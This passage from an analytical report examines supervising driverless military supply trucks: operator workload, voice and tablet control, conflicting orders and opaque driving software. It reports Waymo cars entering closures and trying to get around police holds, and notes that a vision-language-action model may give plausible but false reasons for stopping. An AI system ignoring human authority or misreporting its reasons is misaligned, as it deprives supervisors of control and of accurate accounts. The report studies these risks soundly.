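*Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives* (Stevenson, 2025) reports the largest of the recent experiments, which studied how automation affects a whole convoy team. The 240 participants worked in 40 teams of six. Each team occupied three simulated vehicles, with a driver and a lookout in each. The drivers kept the convoy together, while the lookouts searched for targets and watched a tablet for particular shapes, a task meant to imitate continuous monitoring.

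Every team drove an 18.6-kilometre route four times, for 16 minutes each time. On one drive they had no help. On another, the vehicles drove themselves, and the drivers were told to stay attentive in case they had to take back control. On a third, an object detector alerted the lead vehicle's lookout to targets. The remaining drive combined both kinds of help. After each drive, the participants rated their workload on scales from 0 to 100.

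Automated driving reduced the drivers' average rating for effort from 50 to 39. Their rating for the demands of monitoring performance fell even more, from 58 to 39. The lookouts rated their mental demand at 64 with or without automated driving, and the object detector made almost no difference to it either. (Only one of the three lookouts had the detector, and that person still had to confirm each target by hand.)

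So the drivers' relief did not extend to the people beside them. This matters for a convoy with empty followers because the drivers who would benefit most are gone, while the lead truck's lookout still has to search for threats, with fewer lookouts to help. The drop in the drivers' monitoring score could be welcome relief or a sign that they had stopped paying attention, and self-ratings are not enough to tell which. The participants were also mostly young civilians, and only three had served in the military.

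Wang and colleagues tested whether a different kind of display could improve awareness. Eighteen students and researchers at Cranfield University in England monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone, one at a time. Up to three other vehicles then converged on the monitored vehicle from different directions. Participants reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order. They did this with camera images alone, with a vibrating vest alone, and with both. The vest showed each hazard's direction by where it vibrated. Participants had to learn this code first, because the vest vibrated on their backs even when a hazard was in front of the car.

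With cameras alone, the average awareness score was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone. Adding the vest raised the scores to 25.5 and 21.5, with no significant change in workload. Monitoring the drone was more work with every type of display, probably because hazards could also come from above and below. Giving a supervisor a drone to help watch a convoy may therefore improve their view but make monitoring harder.

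The vest looks promising for a lead crew whose eyes are already busy. But the scores are again self-ratings, and each trial had only about ten seconds of uneventful driving before a tone announced the hazard. A soldier three hours into a supply run would not know when to pay attention, as these participants did. Stevenson's 16-minute drives are also too short to show how well someone monitors a truck over a whole shift. The problems that operators failed to notice in Cummings and Mitchell's study are closer to what a convoy supervisor would face, but the sessions lasted only half an hour and the operators had regular work to do.

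In an Army Research Laboratory study from September 2026, 13 soldiers spent two weeks in a simulation operating a mixed group against a human-controlled enemy force, according to Military Times. The group had one crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and a shared set of small drones launched during the mission. The soldiers adapted quickly, and the workload they reported stayed stable as the missions became more complex.

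This is encouraging about whether a team can learn to manage such a mixture, but much less informative about fan-out, because there were more soldiers than major vehicles. The ratings could also have stayed stable because two weeks of practice offset the harder missions, in which case a less practised team might struggle. Military Times mentions another study by the laboratory, on autonomous reconnaissance, that listed mental load, trust and communications among the subjects that still need research.

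### How many people the robots needed

Field exercises have tended to use more people per robot than the formula might suggest. Early in 2024, after tests at Fort Irwin, California, Army leaders believed one control vehicle could handle two robotic combat vehicles (Breaking Defense, 2024). The control vehicle would carry five soldiers: a driver and two pairs, each operating one robot remotely.

In July 2024, an Army cavalry platoon used two control vehicles and four robots for reconnaissance and security missions. Brigadier General Chad Chalfont, who headed the Army's armour school, said the platoon needed a third control vehicle to operate effectively and to work across different radio networks (Lacdan, 2024, *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*). The unit used three control vehicles at the National Training Center that September. If the third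 had the same crew as the others, there were 15 soldiers for four robots.

Chalfont mentions radio networks, which suggests that part of the shortage was in communication. The platoon had to coordinate internally and report to its company commander. Fan-out omits this work unless someone includes it in the interaction time, which is hard to do before an exercise shows how much of it there is.

These robots were remotely driven scouts, so the ratio does not transfer directly to supply trucks. Neglect time is close to zero in teleoperation, so the formula gives a fan-out of about one. The Army used two operators per robot, presumably because a scout must observe the enemy as well as drive. Convoy followers need much less continuous attention. The 41st Transportation Company needed only two soldiers for a leader and four followers. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one person controlled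 up to eight ground vehicles.

Colonel Scott Shaw, who directed the development of manoeuvre capabilities at Fort Moore, told Lacdan that the Army in some cases had two soldiers to one robot and was working towards one soldier controlling many. More autonomy should help, but someone supervising many self-driving trucks may still have to drive one remotely at short notice. For example, if one of nine independent trucks reaches a crater, the supervisor might spend ten minutes steering it around. If the other eight run for an average of eight minutes before needing help, most of them will probably be waiting when the supervisor finishes.

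## Orders given on the spot by tablet, voice and gesture

Soldiers standing next to a stopped truck may already know what is wrong with it while the supervisor spends ten minutes steering another truck around a crater. If the soldiers can direct the stopped truck themselves, it doesn't have to wait for the supervisor. A *local interface* is any means of directing a vehicle from beside it or from a nearby unit. Some local interfaces are also *informal*, meaning they have no fixed vocabulary and nobody has to keep a record, as with speech or a wave of the hand. The drawback is that the supervisor may see a truck move without knowing who moved it or why.

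### Ways to direct a vehicle from beside it

Soldiers can control a vehicle from the same tablet they use for maps. The Android Tactical Assault Kit (ATAK) is an app in which soldiers share positions, terrain details and other information on a common map. Neya Systems, one of the companies that built ATV-S prototypes, wrote an add-on for driving a ground vehicle from the app, according to Automated Warehouse's *Neya Systems demonstrates ability to use ATAK to control a UGV*. In "unguarded" teleoperation, the soldier steers with a joystick while watching live video. In "guarded" teleoperation, the soldier chooses the direction and the vehicle avoids obstacles. One person at Neya spent about two months solely on reducing the video delay.

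The add-on uses JAUS and IOP, two standards for communicating with uncrewed vehicles, so the same app can drive any vehicle that follows them. This is convenient for a unit that receives vehicles from several suppliers. It also means that the people with a device that can send a valid command may far outnumber the supervisors the Army has assigned. Whether a truck accepts a given person's commands then depends on the permission settings.

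A soldier can also direct a vehicle without touching a device. In follow-me mode, the vehicle uses its sensors to lock onto a person or another vehicle and follow at a set distance. If two soldiers in the same uniform cross paths, the vehicle may start following the wrong one. Hand signals depend on a camera facing the right way and on software that can tell a raised arm meaning "halt" from a soldier stretching. Unless the vehicle saves the images, an investigator cannot check for either kind of mistake.

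Voice control leaves the soldier's hands and eyes free. The Army is paying to develop it in Project Sustainment, under an 18-month contract that Rheinmetall (2026) announced on 31 July. Today's Trucking's *American Rheinmetall taps Harbinger platform for Army autonomous logistics vehicles* gives the contract's length as two years and reports that American Rheinmetall is to deliver four vehicles for supplying company-sized units. Forterra provides the driving software, and the start-up Primordial Labs provides the voice interface, Anura.

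Military Times' *Voice controlled drones a military game changer, Primordial Labs says* (2025) describes a demonstration of Anura on small drones. A former Marine with a headset and a push-to-talk radio told a drone to climb 125 feet and then move 50 metres north of a soccer goal. Users can phrase an order in many ways. Anura works out the intent, breaks it into a sequence of instructions for the vehicle's own autonomy, and monitors their progress. It runs on local hardware and does not use a large language model. Lee Ritholtz, the company's chief executive, said that making soldiers memorise keywords was "doomed to fail". (FlightGlobal describes Anura as responding to "pre-set vocal cues", so it may not always have been this flexible.)

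Voice can be combined with the other channels. Chip.pl's *Cześć Abrams, rozwal wrogi czołg* (2026) mentions a demonstration in which Anura ran as an ATAK add-on on a computer worn by the soldier. The article also gives an example of a spoken order for a robot to follow vehicle number seven from the south-east at 50 metres. This order becomes ambiguous when vehicle seven turns a corner. The robot might stay to the south-east of it, which could take the robot off the road, or stay at the same angle to it, which would no longer be south-east.

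Mechanics can change what a vehicle does without giving it an order. Ukrainian troops began the war using cheap commercial drones for reconnaissance and soon adapted them to carry explosives (Kirichenko, 2026, *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*). Units also work on their ground robots frequently. Ukraine's Third Army Corps reported that one armed UGV held a position for 45 days, with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. That schedule gave about 22 opportunities to change a part or a setting.

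Suppose a workshop fits a supply robot with tyres that have a 5 percent larger circumference, because the old ones sink in mud, but doesn't update the software. The wheel sensors now count too few turns for the distance covered. If the robot relies on them while satellite signals are jammed, it travels 50 metres too far for every kilometre it measures. As with a follower truck that drifts, the supervisor's map shows nothing wrong. The overshoot didn't come from an order, so the supervisor would need a record of the tyre change to explain it.

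### One spoken order, step by step

Suppose a driverless truck has delivered ammunition to a company at the front, and the truck's supervisor is eight kilometres to the rear. Engineers are checking the road home for mines. A corporal wants the truck hidden from drones in the meantime and says into a headset, "Wait by the trees until they're done." Trees stand both north and south of the track, and a second group of soldiers is unloading another vehicle nearby.

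With an engine running, speech-to-text software might transcribe "done" as "gone". The truck would then wait for the engineers to leave, even if they had finished an hour earlier and stayed to eat. New Atlas' *If I could talk to the Main Battle Tank* lists noise and misunderstanding as obstacles to voice control in tanks, and suggests helmet microphones to deal with the noise.

At an earlier public demonstration, Anura sounded an alert instead of carrying out an order it couldn't make out, according to Centrum.cz's *Řekneš a tank poslechne*. This is a sensible safeguard against noise, but a misheard order such as "until they're gone" is still intelligible and would not trigger the alert. Unless the system keeps the audio for an investigator to compare with the text, the mistake will look like something the corporal said.

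**Text to task.** The software now has to turn the sentence into an action, a place and a condition for ending the action. Only the action, "wait", is clear. With two stands of trees and two groups of soldiers, the order has four possible meanings. *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* (Freestone, 2026), an Australian Army paper, explains why such orders work between people. Speakers leave out what listeners can supply from the surroundings, the earlier conversation or shared training. Words like "they" and "here" get their meaning from that context. In a programming language, by contrast, the programmer must state everything.

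Even if the software picks the right group, it cannot directly sense when they are done. It could ask the corporal, wait indefinitely, or rely on something it can detect, such as the road being clear of people. The last option could send the truck into a minefield if the engineers leave the road to take cover from a drone.

Freestone is writing about systems built on large language models. Anura is not one, but most of the argument still applies because the information is missing from the sentence itself. Different software handles this gap differently. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies and the Army Research Laboratory developed a robot-dialogue system that used a statistical classifier, which lets researchers analyse why the system produced a particular behaviour. A useful record would contain the chosen task, its score and the alternatives that came close. If the northern trees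 scored 0.51 and the southern trees 0.49, the choice was almost a guess.

Scout AI's Fury uses a learned model that can devise its own workarounds when it meets an obstacle, according to New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*. If a corporal ordered a truck to hide in the trees and a ditch blocked the way, such a system might find another hiding place. That might help the corporal, or it might leave the corporal searching for the truck. The concern already applies to army vehicles, since Scout AI is one of three companies that received agreements, worth about $15.5 million in total, to put autonomy on the Army's Infantry Support Vehicles, according to the U.S. Army's *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*.

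**Task to route.** The route planner needs coordinates, so "by the trees" might become a point 15 metres from the edge of the wood, because the ground there is firm and easy to reach. The corporal wanted cover from drones but never said so, though any soldier would have understood. Freestone calls this unstated purpose an implicit intent and notes that nobody can extract it from the command alone. The record from this step is the most precise, with a destination and a list of points along the way. It can show that the truck went where the planner sent it, but not that this was the wrong place to hide.

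Finally, the truck has to drive the route using its own sensors, which can miss obstacles. *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment* (Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues) describes a 2008 test at Fort Bliss, Texas, in which thirteen soldiers in a moving vehicle controlled an uncrewed one over a 3.3-kilometre course at up to 16 km/h. In one mode, they adjusted a distant waypoint while the vehicle planned the nearer part of the path. The course had barrels, which the vehicle's laser scanner could detect, and traffic cones, which were too short for it to detect. The planned route went through some of the cones, so the soldiers had to steer around them.

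The soldiers could do this because they were watching the camera picture. In the ammunition example, the engineers might mark the edge of the cleared ground with cones, and the truck could flatten them on its way to the correct trees. Its planned and measured positions would still match closely, so a supervisor would have to see the camera picture or the cones themselves to know what it had driven over.

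If each of the four steps preserved the meaning of an order 97 percent of the time, to take an illustrative figure, and the errors were independent, the whole sequence would get only about 89 percent of orders right (0.97⁴). A good score for speech recognition alone is therefore weak evidence that the truck will end up in the right place.

In October 2026 General Dynamics Land Systems and Primordial Labs agreed to bring Anura to combat vehicles, including Abrams tanks, but not to use it for firing weapons. According to Centrum.cz, their reason is that communications, sensors, displays and drone control are easy to verify and certify, while firing is not. Excluding weapons fire from voice control is prudent, but "easy to verify" seems optimistic for uncrewed vehicles, at least when the order is as loose as the corporal's.

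### Two people directing one truck

Suppose the software gets everything right and the truck sets off for the northern trees. On the supervisor's map, its marker moves from the unloading point away from the road. The supervisor can see the movement but not the instruction behind it. The truck might be avoiding an obstacle, someone might be stealing it, or its position estimate might be wrong. Nobody answers the radio, so the supervisor orders a halt. The truck stops in an open field, where any drone could see it. The corporal tells it to carry on. To the supervisor, the truck now seems to be disobeying, so the supervisor orders another halt.

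Both of them have acted reasonably. The corporal knows about the mines and the drones, and the supervisor knows that another company is waiting for the truck. Giving priority to the higher rank would settle the dispute, but the winner would still lack the other person's information.

Another simple rule is to obey the latest order, but a slow radio link can make it unclear which order is latest. Suppose the supervisor sends "return to depot" at 14:02:00 and it takes 40 seconds to arrive. The corporal tells the truck to wait at 14:02:20. The supervisor's order is older but arrives last, so a truck that obeys the most recent arrival will drive onto the road the engineers are still checking. Time stamps would let the truck ignore the older order, but they would not help if the supervisor gave the same order ten seconds after the corporal's, still without knowing about the mines.

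Waymo's robotaxis had the opposite problem in November 2026, when people on the spot had authority over the road but could not get a car to comply. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November. The next day, on a freeway in San Francisco, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

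The officers were holding traffic so that someone could clear debris from the road. Several of them had to use their cars to block the Waymo, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The Highway Patrol said publicly that it had no communication with the company about the incident, but it is unclear whether officers tried to reach Waymo's remote support staff at the time. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of one officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. The patrol cars' positions were an order to stay back, which a human driver would normally have understood.

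Similar incidents in May had already led Waymo to recall its whole fleet. According to the recall filing, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Better perception might fix the first problem, but the second would require changing the software's priorities. An army truck could fail in either way when approaching a military policeman who is holding traffic back from a damaged bridge.

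Waymo reports that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. A vehicle that is very good at avoiding collisions can still be bad at recognising a local instruction it rarely encounters.

Armies cannot simply have supply vehicles obey whoever is standing in the road, because an enemy near the front who could stop a truck by raising a hand would soon do so. California can require driverless cars to respond to emergency vehicles because impostors are rare on its freeways.

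### When the radio link is poor

An army could avoid conflicting orders by having each vehicle accept commands only from its assigned supervisor. This would work well on a quiet road with a good link, but much less well where uncrewed supply vehicles are most useful. Kirichenko cites a BBC report that ground robots were delivering up to 90 percent of supplies to Ukrainian front-line positions around Pokrovsk in November 2025. Drones had made ordinary vehicles extremely dangerous to use there, so a robot waiting for a distant supervisor is a target, as are the soldiers unloading it.

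The American last-mile vehicles, designed to work out of the supervisor's sight, face the same difficulty. If the link fails at the delivery point, the receiving soldiers may be the only people who can move the vehicle under cover or send it back with a casualty. They can also see the ground directly rather than through a delayed camera feed. Anura needs no connection to a distant server, so a nearby soldier could still use it while the enemy jams long-range communications.

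These are strong reasons to allow some local control, but weaker ones to let anyone give any order. Ritholtz says the Army needs "any soldier, in any formation" to be able to control any system, but the corporal only needs to move this truck, for the next half hour, within a few hundred metres.

### What each safeguard costs

The simplest safeguard is a read-back, in which the system repeats an order and waits for confirmation before acting. A word-for-word read-back would let the corporal catch "gone" in place of "done", but it would not reveal that the software had chosen the southern trees. Freestone therefore recommends something closer to a back-brief, which Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) describe as a restatement that soldiers give before they act, to reveal misunderstandings. Here the system might reply: "Park inside the northern tree line. Wait until the engineers report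 the road clear. Confirm?"

This might take eight seconds, which hardly matters for a truck that will be parked for half an hour. The same delay would be dangerous when the order is to stop, because a truck at 20 km/h covers 44 metres in eight seconds. Stop orders should therefore take effect at once, with any read-back afterwards. A spoken reply may also be unwelcome close to the enemy, though a headset or a tablet would solve that. Freestone adds that a back-brief cannot guarantee that the machine will do what it described. The corporal still needs to watch where the truck goes.

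A restricted vocabulary removes much of the ambiguity before the order reaches the software. The corporal might have to say "Hold at Delta until released", where Delta is a marked point on the map. This specifies the place, and the software no longer has to determine whether anyone is "done". However, soldiers must learn the phrases and remember them under fire, and a soldier from another unit may not know them. Somebody must also remember to release the truck, which could wait at Delta all night if the corporal is wounded.

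Ritholtz's objection to keywords is reasonable when a system has hundreds of them, but a supply truck could probably manage with about a dozen. Ordinary speech could still help to set up the order. UAS Vision's *Startup Figures the Best Way to Control Drones is Talking to Them* describes Anura users dropping named pins on a shared map by voice, such as a pin called "Delta" 50 metres from their own position. The corporal could describe the place aloud, check the pin on a tablet, and then use the fixed phrase to send the truck there.

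Neither safeguard prevents the supervisor from giving a conflicting order. To prevent that, only one person at a time can control the truck's movement. Anyone else can stop it in an emergency, but has to ask that person to move it. To hand over, the supervisor offers control, the corporal accepts, and the truck confirms the change to both. This may take 20 seconds when the link works. If the link is down, the corporal needs control but the supervisor cannot offer it.

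Arranging the handover in advance avoids this problem. The supervisor could set the truck to accept orders from the receiving unit for 30 minutes after it reaches the delivery point, and only within 500 metres. The truck must then be able to recognise the receiving unit. A tablet can require a login, but a voice is harder to authenticate. Centrum.cz notes that researchers have fooled voice systems in general with false commands sent by ultrasound or light, and that Primordial Labs has not published what protection Anura has. Until it does, voice orders should probably require a device that the truck already recognises, though this makes them less convenient, particularly if the soldier with the tablet has been hit.

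The truck can also notify the supervisor automatically whenever it accepts a local order. To be useful, the notice should include the sender, the original words, the software's interpretation, the destination and the condition for leaving. The supervisor would learn little more from "Local order accepted" than from the moving marker. A few lines of text need far less capacity than video, so they may get through on a weak link, but any transmission could help the enemy locate the truck.

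Notices take up the supervisor's attention as well. If eight trucks each receive six local orders an hour, the supervisor gets 48 notices, which take four minutes to read at five seconds each. Approving each order, at 20 seconds apiece, would take 16 minutes of every hour, and the trucks would have to wait for approval. Notice without approval is therefore the better default for small movements near the delivery point. Approval makes more sense for orders that would send a truck to another unit or onto an unchecked road.

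Freestone's recommendations are based on linguistics and military practice rather than trials with supply vehicles, so it is uncertain how much each safeguard would help. Judging by the reasoning alone, a paraphrased read-back is the best safeguard against misunderstood orders, and a single holder of control with automatic notices is the best against conflicting ones. The combination is weakest when the link is down, because the corporal can still move the truck under the arrangement made in advance, but the truck can't send the notice until contact returns. If the corporal has sent the truck somewhere the supervisor knows to be dangerous, the supervisor will find out too late to object.

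## Driving software that soldiers cannot inspect

A truck's driving software can also stop it without an order. Suppose a driverless supply truck is following a forest track when its software classifies a tree's shadow as a ditch and stops the truck. The supervisor wants to know whether the ditch is real. If the software is *opaque*, meaning that its users cannot inspect the reasons for its actions, finding out may take much longer than the truck can safely wait.

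### Learned, proprietary and secret

Many driving systems now use neural networks, which learn from examples. Training adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs match the examples well enough. To classify a patch of track, the network combines the camera's pixels with these weights in successive layers of arithmetic. No single weight contains a rule about ditches, so even the engineers who trained the network can read every number in the file and still not know why a shadow changed the result.

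Even simple software can be impossible to inspect if it is proprietary. A vendor might write a one-line rule that treats any drop deeper than 30 cm as a ditch, but the army's engineers cannot read that line if the army has bought only the right to run the program. American procurement rules generally give the government broad rights in software whose development it paid for and narrow rights in software a company developed with its own money. According to Military Embedded Systems, the Army used Other Transaction Authority agreements for the Infantry Squad Vehicle (ISV), a light truck that carries nine soldiers. These agreements fall outside most of the standard rules, so the Army and the vendor have to negotiate what the Army may inspect.

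Secrecy can keep the crew from learning things that others in the same army know. Testers might find that the software mistakes shadows for ditches when the sun is low, and then classify the report. That would be reasonable, because an enemy who read it could stop a convoy with a few strips of dark cloth. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, asks how to govern "inherently opaque algorithms employed in an inherently secretive environment". DiNapoli writes mainly about targeting, but the crew of a supply truck can face the same combination of opacity and secrecy.

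A remedy for one of these problems does little for the others. If the army buys the code, the weights and the training data, its engineers can read the one-line rule but not the neural network. To understand the network, they have to run experiments, such as lightening the shadow in a recorded picture to see whether the truck would still have stopped. If the results are classified, somebody with authority has to release a short warning to the crew, such as "expect false ditches under trees in low sun", which reveals less than the full report. The army can release a warning at any time, but it should secure its inspection rights before it signs the contract, because the vendor has less reason to grant them afterwards.

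### Cost maps that people can read

Many off-road planners divide the ground into a grid and give each cell a cost, a number for how undesirable it is to drive there. The planner then looks for a route with a low total cost. The simplest way to fill in this *cost map*, according to the review of earlier work in *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (2023), is to measure the height of the terrain and assign a high cost to any cell containing something tall.

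A technician can check such a map. Suppose the rule gives a cost of 100 to any cell that differs in height from its neighbour by more than 30 cm, and 1 to every other cell. When the truck will not cross a red cell, the technician selects it and sees a height difference of 42 cm. If a tape measure shows flat ground, the sensor is wrong. If there is a 42 cm step but the truck could easily climb it, the rule is too strict.

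If the heights come from lidar, this planner would probably have driven over the shadow, because lidar supplies its own light. Tall grass is a bigger problem for it. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) reports a field trial in which a height-based method treated grass and bushes as impassable and found no route. On the same course, a learned method called WayFASTER made the opposite mistake and treated a log as open ground. In another trial, it missed rocks under leaves. The paper's own learned method got past the log in two of three attempts. A planner that people can inspect doesn't necessarily drive better, and an army might reasonably accept some opacity in exchange for fewer unnecessary halts.

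The gains from learning can be large. *RoadRunner* (2024) trained a network on measurements that X-Racer, an off-road system from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had combined in hindsight. The network's estimates of how hard the ground is to cross had 52 percent lower squared error than X-Racer's, with about a quarter of the delay. It can also predict ground that the sensors have not measured. This helps a fast vehicle, but it means that a green cell on the supervisor's map may be a prediction. The display should mark predicted cells differently from measured ones.

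Some systems are only partly opaque. In *TerrainNet* (2023), a neural network estimates the type and height of the ground, and a written formula converts these estimates into costs. In the real-world version, the formula multiplies the cost of the ground type by the square of the speed, so the same bush adds four times as much cost at 10 metres per second as at 5. An engineer can use the formula to explain why the truck avoids the bush at speed. But if the network has labelled a shadow as a ditch, the formula shows only how that label affected the cost, not why the network chose it.

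Whether a vehicle should cross an obstacle or avoid it can depend on its speed. *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026) tested a vehicle that accelerated towards a ditch and jumped it. With settings that imitated a slow vehicle, the same model avoided the ditch. Armies are unlikely to want loaded ammunition trucks to jump ditches, but a supervisor who saw any vehicle accelerate towards one would probably press stop, perhaps when stopping was most dangerous. A map with one fixed colour per cell cannot show that a ditch is passable at one speed but not at another.

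Engineers may also remove the part of the software that people can inspect in order to improve the driving. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that tall grass and overhanging plants appeared in the robot's height map as "phantom" walls across open paths. It proposes either filtering out the vegetation or dropping the height map and learning to drive directly from colour video. The second option might well produce a faster robot, but engineers could no longer check the map for phantom walls, so an unexplained halt would be harder to diagnose.

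### The systems chosen for the Infantry Squad Vehicle

The three companies the Army chose in August 2025 were Overland AI, Forterra and Scout AI. Overland AI has the clearest link to Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER), DARPA's off-road driving programme, which began in 2021. DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026) describes the result as a collection of algorithms, datasets and neural networks that can drive any suitably equipped vehicle without satellite navigation or a mapped route. It names Overland AI, which came out of a University of Washington laboratory, as one of the companies that grew out of the programme. It does not name Forterra or Scout AI. (Carnegie Robotics, the Army's choice for its heavy supply trucks, built RACER's larger test vehicle, but that does not establish that the trucks use RACER software.)

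The companies disclose a good deal about what their products are for and much less about how they reach a decision:

- **Overland AI** sells OverDrive, the driving software, and OverWatch, a screen from which one person can manage several vehicles. Army Recognition's *Overland AI to develop autonomous Infantry Squad Vehicles* calls them proprietary and reports that OverDrive maps terrain in real time with passive sensors. Passive sensors, such as cameras, emit nothing that an enemy could detect, but a camera is more easily misled by shadows than lidar is.
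- **Forterra** sells AutoDrive, which runs on more than 200 vehicles in active service, according to Military Times. A company spokesperson said Forterra had completed 88 casualty evacuations in Ukraine. This is evidence that the vehicles are useful in combat, though not of how often they stop for no good reason.
- **Scout AI** sells Fury, a family of vision-language-action models, which take in pictures and words and produce actions. Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, describes a demonstration in which a model with more than 100 billion parameters (roughly, weights) planned the mission, and models with about 10 billion ran on the ground vehicle and the drones. Scout AI (2026) contrasts Fury with systems built on "hand-engineered code and conditional logic", which are the kind a technician could in principle read.

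Soldiers were due to evaluate the three systems on ISVs in May 2026, but in September 2025 the Army decided to let each company bring its own vehicle, according to Breaking Defense's *Army shaking up new autonomy initiative, pivoting away from ISVs*. By August 2026 the Army had dropped the ISV from the programme and was testing the software on the Polaris MRZR, a small off-road vehicle, as Breaking Defense's *Army subbing Polaris MRZR unmanned trucks for ISVs* (2026) reported. Polaris had supplied 12 MRZRs, and all three companies said they were still taking part. Using one type of vehicle should make the comparison fairer.

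The Army does not appear to have published any results. Soldiers of the 1st Cavalry Division tried Scout AI's driving model at Fort Hood in April (Winston, 2026, *The First Team tests autonomous vehicles*), but the Army's short notice gives no distances, failures or takeovers. Overland AI (2026) gives more detail about a month-long exercise at Fort Polk, and reports that four of its ULTRA vehicles cut a brigade's resupply times by about 50 percent. One drove 8 kilometres to resupply a sniper team while another acted as a decoy, a tactic the soldiers devised themselves. The company does not report how often someone had to step in, and this cannot be inferred from the faster deliveries, because a truck that often stops needlessly could still halve delivery times if an attentive operator restarts it quickly.

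Off-road performance was recently a known weakness. Military Times reported that Major General Glenn Dean, then in charge of the Army's ground combat programmes, said after a 2024 assessment that industry was "nowhere near where people think" and that the tests had covered only trails and unimproved roads. DARPA says that RACER vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention in autumn 2025, so the software has probably improved a lot since, but a supervisor cannot tell how much without counts of halts and takeovers.

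### A shadow classed as a ditch

Roboticists call ditches and holes *negative obstacles*. A camera close to the ground captures little of a ditch except its near edge and perhaps a dark band, and a shadow can look much the same. *Blind-Wayfarer* (2025) notes that high-contrast shadows under a forest canopy make systems that rely on visual features less reliable. The perception software in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) is also sensitive to changes in lighting. It has a category for ground it cannot assess, most importantly negative obstacles. A cautious vehicle will therefore sometimes halt when there is no obstacle.

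Four groups could investigate the truck's halt on the forest track. The times here are rough estimates that assume the truck has a working radio link and a good recorder.

| Who | What they could find out | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | That the truck reports a ditch, and perhaps from the camera that the track looks flat | Under a minute |
| Unit's technician | Whether a lens is dirty or a sensor has failed, and which software version is running | An hour or more, after reaching the truck |
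| Army's engineers | Whether the shadow caused the halt | Days to weeks, if they may run the software on recorded data |
| Vendor | Whether the training data lacked similar shadows, and whether retraining prevents the halt | Days to weeks |

An aerial survey might help the supervisor, who has to choose before anyone else has an answer. In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026), a planner that used aerial data avoided quarries that are hard to detect from a vehicle but obvious in overhead lidar. That planner was still too cautious around drainage edges, so it might have sent the truck on a needless detour. The survey would also miss a trench dug after it was done.

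By the time the technician arrives, the shadow has moved with the sun. The truck may drive over the same spot without stopping, and the technician may report no fault. Repeated driving can also change the ground. In the *Multistep Belief Space* trials, the vehicle's wheels flattened bushes and grass until a light trail formed, and its speed on repeated courses changed substantially. A second run is a poor test unless somebody has saved the sensor data from the first.

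With that data, the Army's engineers could make edited copies of the recording. One copy might lighten the shadow, another keep the shadow but remove the tree, and a third move the shadow two metres along the track. If the software halts whenever the dark band is present and never when it is absent, the shadow almost certainly mattered. The engineers would still not know whether the network had reacted to its darkness, its sharp edge or its width, though further copies could narrow this down.

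If the contract does not let the engineers run the software on their own computers, they can lay a dark tarpaulin across a flat track and send the truck towards it to see whether it stops. This takes longer than running the software and covers fewer cases, but it does not require the vendor's permission to read the code. Only the vendor can normally check the training data. It might find thousands of ditches and hardly any tree shadows, which would suggest a cause and a fix. Even then, the vendor would be inferring the reason for this particular halt from its general knowledge of the network.

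### What an update does to the crew's experience

The usual fix is to retrain the network with more examples of shadows. DARPA's programme manager, Stuart Young, said that retraining that used to take weeks can now take a day. The Army wants to make use of this speed. *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview*, a February 2026 briefing by Gibbs and Keller, lists a pipeline for updating software "at tactical edge", meaning close to the fighting. According to MeriTalk, Colonel Christopher Hill, who runs the office behind the Hawaii trials, told reporters he fully expected the vehicles to be better the next time the Army saw them.

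Better software can make the crew's knowledge out of date. Suppose that nine out of ten "ditch" halts are false alarms, and the crew has learned to glance at the picture and press "resume". An update removes 90 percent of the false alarms, keeps all the real ones, and doesn't change how the alert looks on the screen. There are now 0.9 false halts for every real ditch instead of nine, so pressing "resume" without a careful look is wrong about 53 percent of the time, up from 10 percent.

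Retraining may also introduce a new weakness. A network that has learned to ignore dark bands might ignore some real ditches in the shade. The crew, who have only seen the truck be too cautious, would have no reason to watch for this.

Test evidence also goes out of date when the software is updated. If the old version stopped for 300 real ditches in a row, engineers could be 95 percent confident that it missed fewer than about 1 percent of ditches like those, but that figure does not automatically apply to the new version. Running recordings of those 300 ditches through the new network would recover much of the evidence within hours, and the crew could learn which habits to drop from a list of the cases where the two versions disagree. Some evidence would still be missing, because a vehicle running the new version might approach a ditch at a different speed or angle and so capture different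 images.

Another approach is to keep some parts of the software fixed. *Army's S&T Investment in Ground Vehicle Robotics* (Mills, 2018), a set of Army slides, proposes confining safety-critical functions to as few components as possible because autonomous systems will keep changing. For example, the emergency-stop function could stay the same while the vendor retrains the network that classifies terrain. The crew's knowledge of stopping distances would then remain valid. The terrain network is much harder to keep fixed because it is the part that most needs to improve.

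### Explanations written after the fact

A vision-language-action model can produce sentences as well as actions, so the supervisor could ask the truck why it stopped and might get the answer, "I stopped because there is a ditch ahead." That may not be the real cause, because the model may have learned to write such answers from examples in which people described driving scenes and gave sensible reasons for stopping in front of a dark band. The truck could have stopped because of something else, such as glare on the lens, and the answer would be the same.

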